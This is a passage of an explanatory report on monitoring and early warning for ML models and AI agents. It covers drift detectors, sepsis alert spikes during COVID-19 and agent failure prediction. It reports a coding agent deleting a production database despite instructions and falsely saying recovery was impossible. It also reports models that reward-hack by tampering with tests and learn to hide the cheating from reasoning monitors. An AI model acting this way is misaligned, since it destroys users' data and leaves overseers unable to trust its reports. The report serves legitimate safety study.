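Badea and colleagues also tested which signal best predicted the size of the harm. For errors in the models' probabilities, the shift in the average probability was the best predictor, with a typical prediction error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm. The internal signals did no better than that guess. However, an internal signal best predicted the harm to the models' ability to rank patients. A hospital therefore needs to decide which kind of harm matters most to it before choosing a signal to monitor.

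Software made these alterations, and both models scored below the study's own quality threshold. Two better models in a follow-up experiment gave the same result for the harmless changes, so poor model quality probably doesn't explain that result.

Some drift detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with daily samples from the same census data. The Population Stability Index, a common measure in banking, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each sample contained 50 people. It raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days with samples of 200 people, and on none with samples of 300.

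The index sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with its past share. With 50 people, each bin holds only about five, so the shares vary a lot by chance. On average, chance alone gives an index of roughly 9 divided by the sample size, or 0.18 for 50 people, which is just under the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. The simulation checked 14 features each day.

Another detector, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raised an alarm on less than one day in 30 and caught up to 90% of the days with strong drift. The detector that raised the fewest alarms of the five caught almost none of those days. Singh writes that a stricter threshold cuts false alarms substantially, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it. Singh did not measure whether the drift harmed any model's accuracy, so a company would still need to find out how much of the detected drift matters.

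### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

Many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In spring 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused these alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case.

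| Week | Patients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Over six weeks, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. In the week after the first case, total alerts fell slightly because hospitals were emptying, which hid the fact that each remaining patient was already more likely to set off an alert.

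The share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. Anyone monitoring it would have seen an obvious change by the second week after that case. Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, so managers watching this share might have noticed the problem a week or two earlier. But a single hospital's figures would have varied more than the average of 24, making the change harder to recognise.

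Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the figures cannot show that it got worse. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so a larger share of them may have needed attention. The share of patients with an alert could have warned managers about the workload, but not about the accuracy of the alerts.

Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that well-resourced hospitals also have a limited capacity to respond. If nurses can answer 1,000 alerts a day, another 363 add little protection and may delay the response to more urgent ones.

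### Newer tests on language models and agents

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that early signals for language models are weak or late. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms for long chatbot conversations. The researchers developed their alarm rules on one model and then applied them unchanged to two others. For each of those two models, they used 18 conversations into which they had introduced drift and 12 without it.

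One alarm did not require the correct answers, so a company could use it on live conversations. With Llama-3 70B, it went off in 11 of the 18 drifting conversations and 6 of the 12 steady ones. With Gemma 3 12B, it went off in 16 of 18 drifting conversations and 3 of 12 steady ones. If the alarm in the $500,000 example performed like this, the break-even cost of a false alarm would fall from $40,000 to about $3,000 with the Llama results and $9,000 with the Gemma results.

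A stricter alarm can miss most changes. In another experiment from the study, when the researchers set thresholds to keep false alarms to 5%, the best configuration detected only 6.7% of changes. A drift alarm needs a healthy period for comparison, but the chatbots' performance began to decline from the first turn.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested an alarm based on how varied a small model's internal numbers were during training. The alarm detected every kind of damage the researchers introduced, each within 60 training steps. But direct measurements revealed the damage about as early, so the alarm gave no useful lead time. It also eventually went off in all three healthy runs, though the false alarm rate is very uncertain with so few runs.

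An agent's own confidence is the most obvious early signal. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models researched difficult questions online and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal tested averaged more than 0.60, which is little better than guessing. Even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

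The main reason seems to be that agents change direction. On one set of questions, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 switches. Low confidence at step five often concerned an idea that the agent had dropped by step ten. Li and colleagues found that letting agents finish and then retrying the doubtful answers worked better than interrupting them.

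An agent's confidence becomes informative only at its last step, which favors waiting until then to judge its work. A wrong answer to a research question does little damage if somebody checks it before use, but an agent that moves money may have done irreversible harm by its last step.

Agents are also slow to detect that they are failing. In *BAGEN* (2026), models attempted Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes into place, on a limited budget. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. The rate of these predictions fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

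Other studies report much better early predictions, but *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a programming task to forecast the result before the agent starts. This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.841, in the range that researchers report for systems that monitor the agent closely. Some of those systems may therefore be detecting hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong.

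If an agent fails nine of ten attempts at a hard task and one of ten at an easy task, a predictor that always forecasts failure on the hard task will look accurate, but an operator cannot use it to decide which of the ten attempts to save. It can still help before the work starts by showing which tasks need closer supervision, much as unsolved tasks did in OpenAI's hacking evaluation.

Some failures can be predicted early. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents unreliable search results and found that a simple statistical model could often predict failure after the first tool call, using clues such as how many words the question shared with the result. The cause of the failure was already visible in that first result, whereas in the experiments by Li and colleagues the decisive step often came later. Companies may therefore get useful warning of failures caused by bad inputs, but very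 little warning of those caused by an agent's bad decisions.

A monitor can also learn from past runs, as in *PrefixGuard* (2026). Most records show only whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the monitor has to work out which earlier steps were dangerous. OpenAI's retrospective test of its own monitor had an advantage because investigators had already identified the dangerous steps.

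### When harm is faster than any response

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the app's production database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, according to his posts at the time.

A deletion of this kind takes seconds. According to the OECD's record, another coding agent erased PocketOS's database and its backups in nine seconds. Even if an alarm had sounded as the command began, nobody could have read it and intervened in time. The harm avoided in the formula would be zero, so the alarm would have no value even with perfect sensitivity and no false alarms.

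A check before the action solves the timing problem because the action can't run until the check is finished. The check might be a fixed rule, a second AI model or a person's approval. This works best when the dangerous actions are rare, easy to recognise and hard to undo. If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and four of them would delete data, a person spending 30 seconds on each could review those four in two minutes. Reviewing all 2,000 would take almost 17 hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving them without reading them.

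Lemkin's instruction was a kind of check, but the agent could disregard it because it was only text. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that a model only propose actions, while separate software decides which may go ahead. Low-risk actions could run automatically. A person would confirm medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from those that hold live data, so that an agent working on the code cannot delete customers' records by mistake.

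Backups turn permanent harm into temporary harm. Lemkin recovered the data even though the agent had said recovery was impossible. With reliable backups, outcome monitoring may be enough for accidental deletions. However, the backups have to be stored where the agent cannot delete them, as the PocketOS case shows, and they do not help once private data have leaked.

Checking each action before it runs works less well when harm builds up from many steps that each look acceptable. Such a check would have had to flag each of the agents' notes on OpenAI's package server as part of a problem. An alarm based on the whole sequence is more likely to catch this kind of harm, provided the sequence lasts long enough for somebody to respond.

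### Training a model against its own warning signal

Using a warning signal in training can make it less useful for monitoring. For example, if a monitor can detect cheating in a model's written reasoning, developers may want to penalise the model whenever the monitor flags it. The model may then stop cheating, but it may also keep cheating without writing about it, so that the monitor no longer detects the harm.

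OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests for its code. A monitor model that read the first model's reasoning could be much better at catching this than one that saw only its actions and outputs. When OpenAI added the monitor to training, a little pressure improved the model's behaviour, but with too much the model kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions.

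Google has since published figures from an accidental case. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had been acting on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) contains the key passage.

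| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. The solutions suggest that it had increased.

As a rough calculation, suppose a monitor catches every hack the model mentions but no silent ones, and hacks rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would fall from 89 to 80. The monitor's sensitivity would drop from 89% to 64%, and it would raise fewer alarms even though the model hacked more often. The actual number of hacks may have changed by a different amount, because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking.

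One small run is limited evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. But Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

Google found the silent hacks because it had a second measure, the solutions themselves. Developers can use a warning signal more safely if they keep it out of the reward and fix what it reveals, for example by repairing a test that is easy to cheat. They also need to compare the signal regularly with outcomes measured another way. Otherwise, fewer alarms could mean either that the model has improved or that the monitor has stopped working.

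Keeping monitors out of training may not be enough to preserve the signal. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that the ability to monitor written reasoning could be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their other decisions affect it. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. A monitor's sensitivity, measured on one model, may therefore not hold for the next, so developers would have to measure it again before each release.
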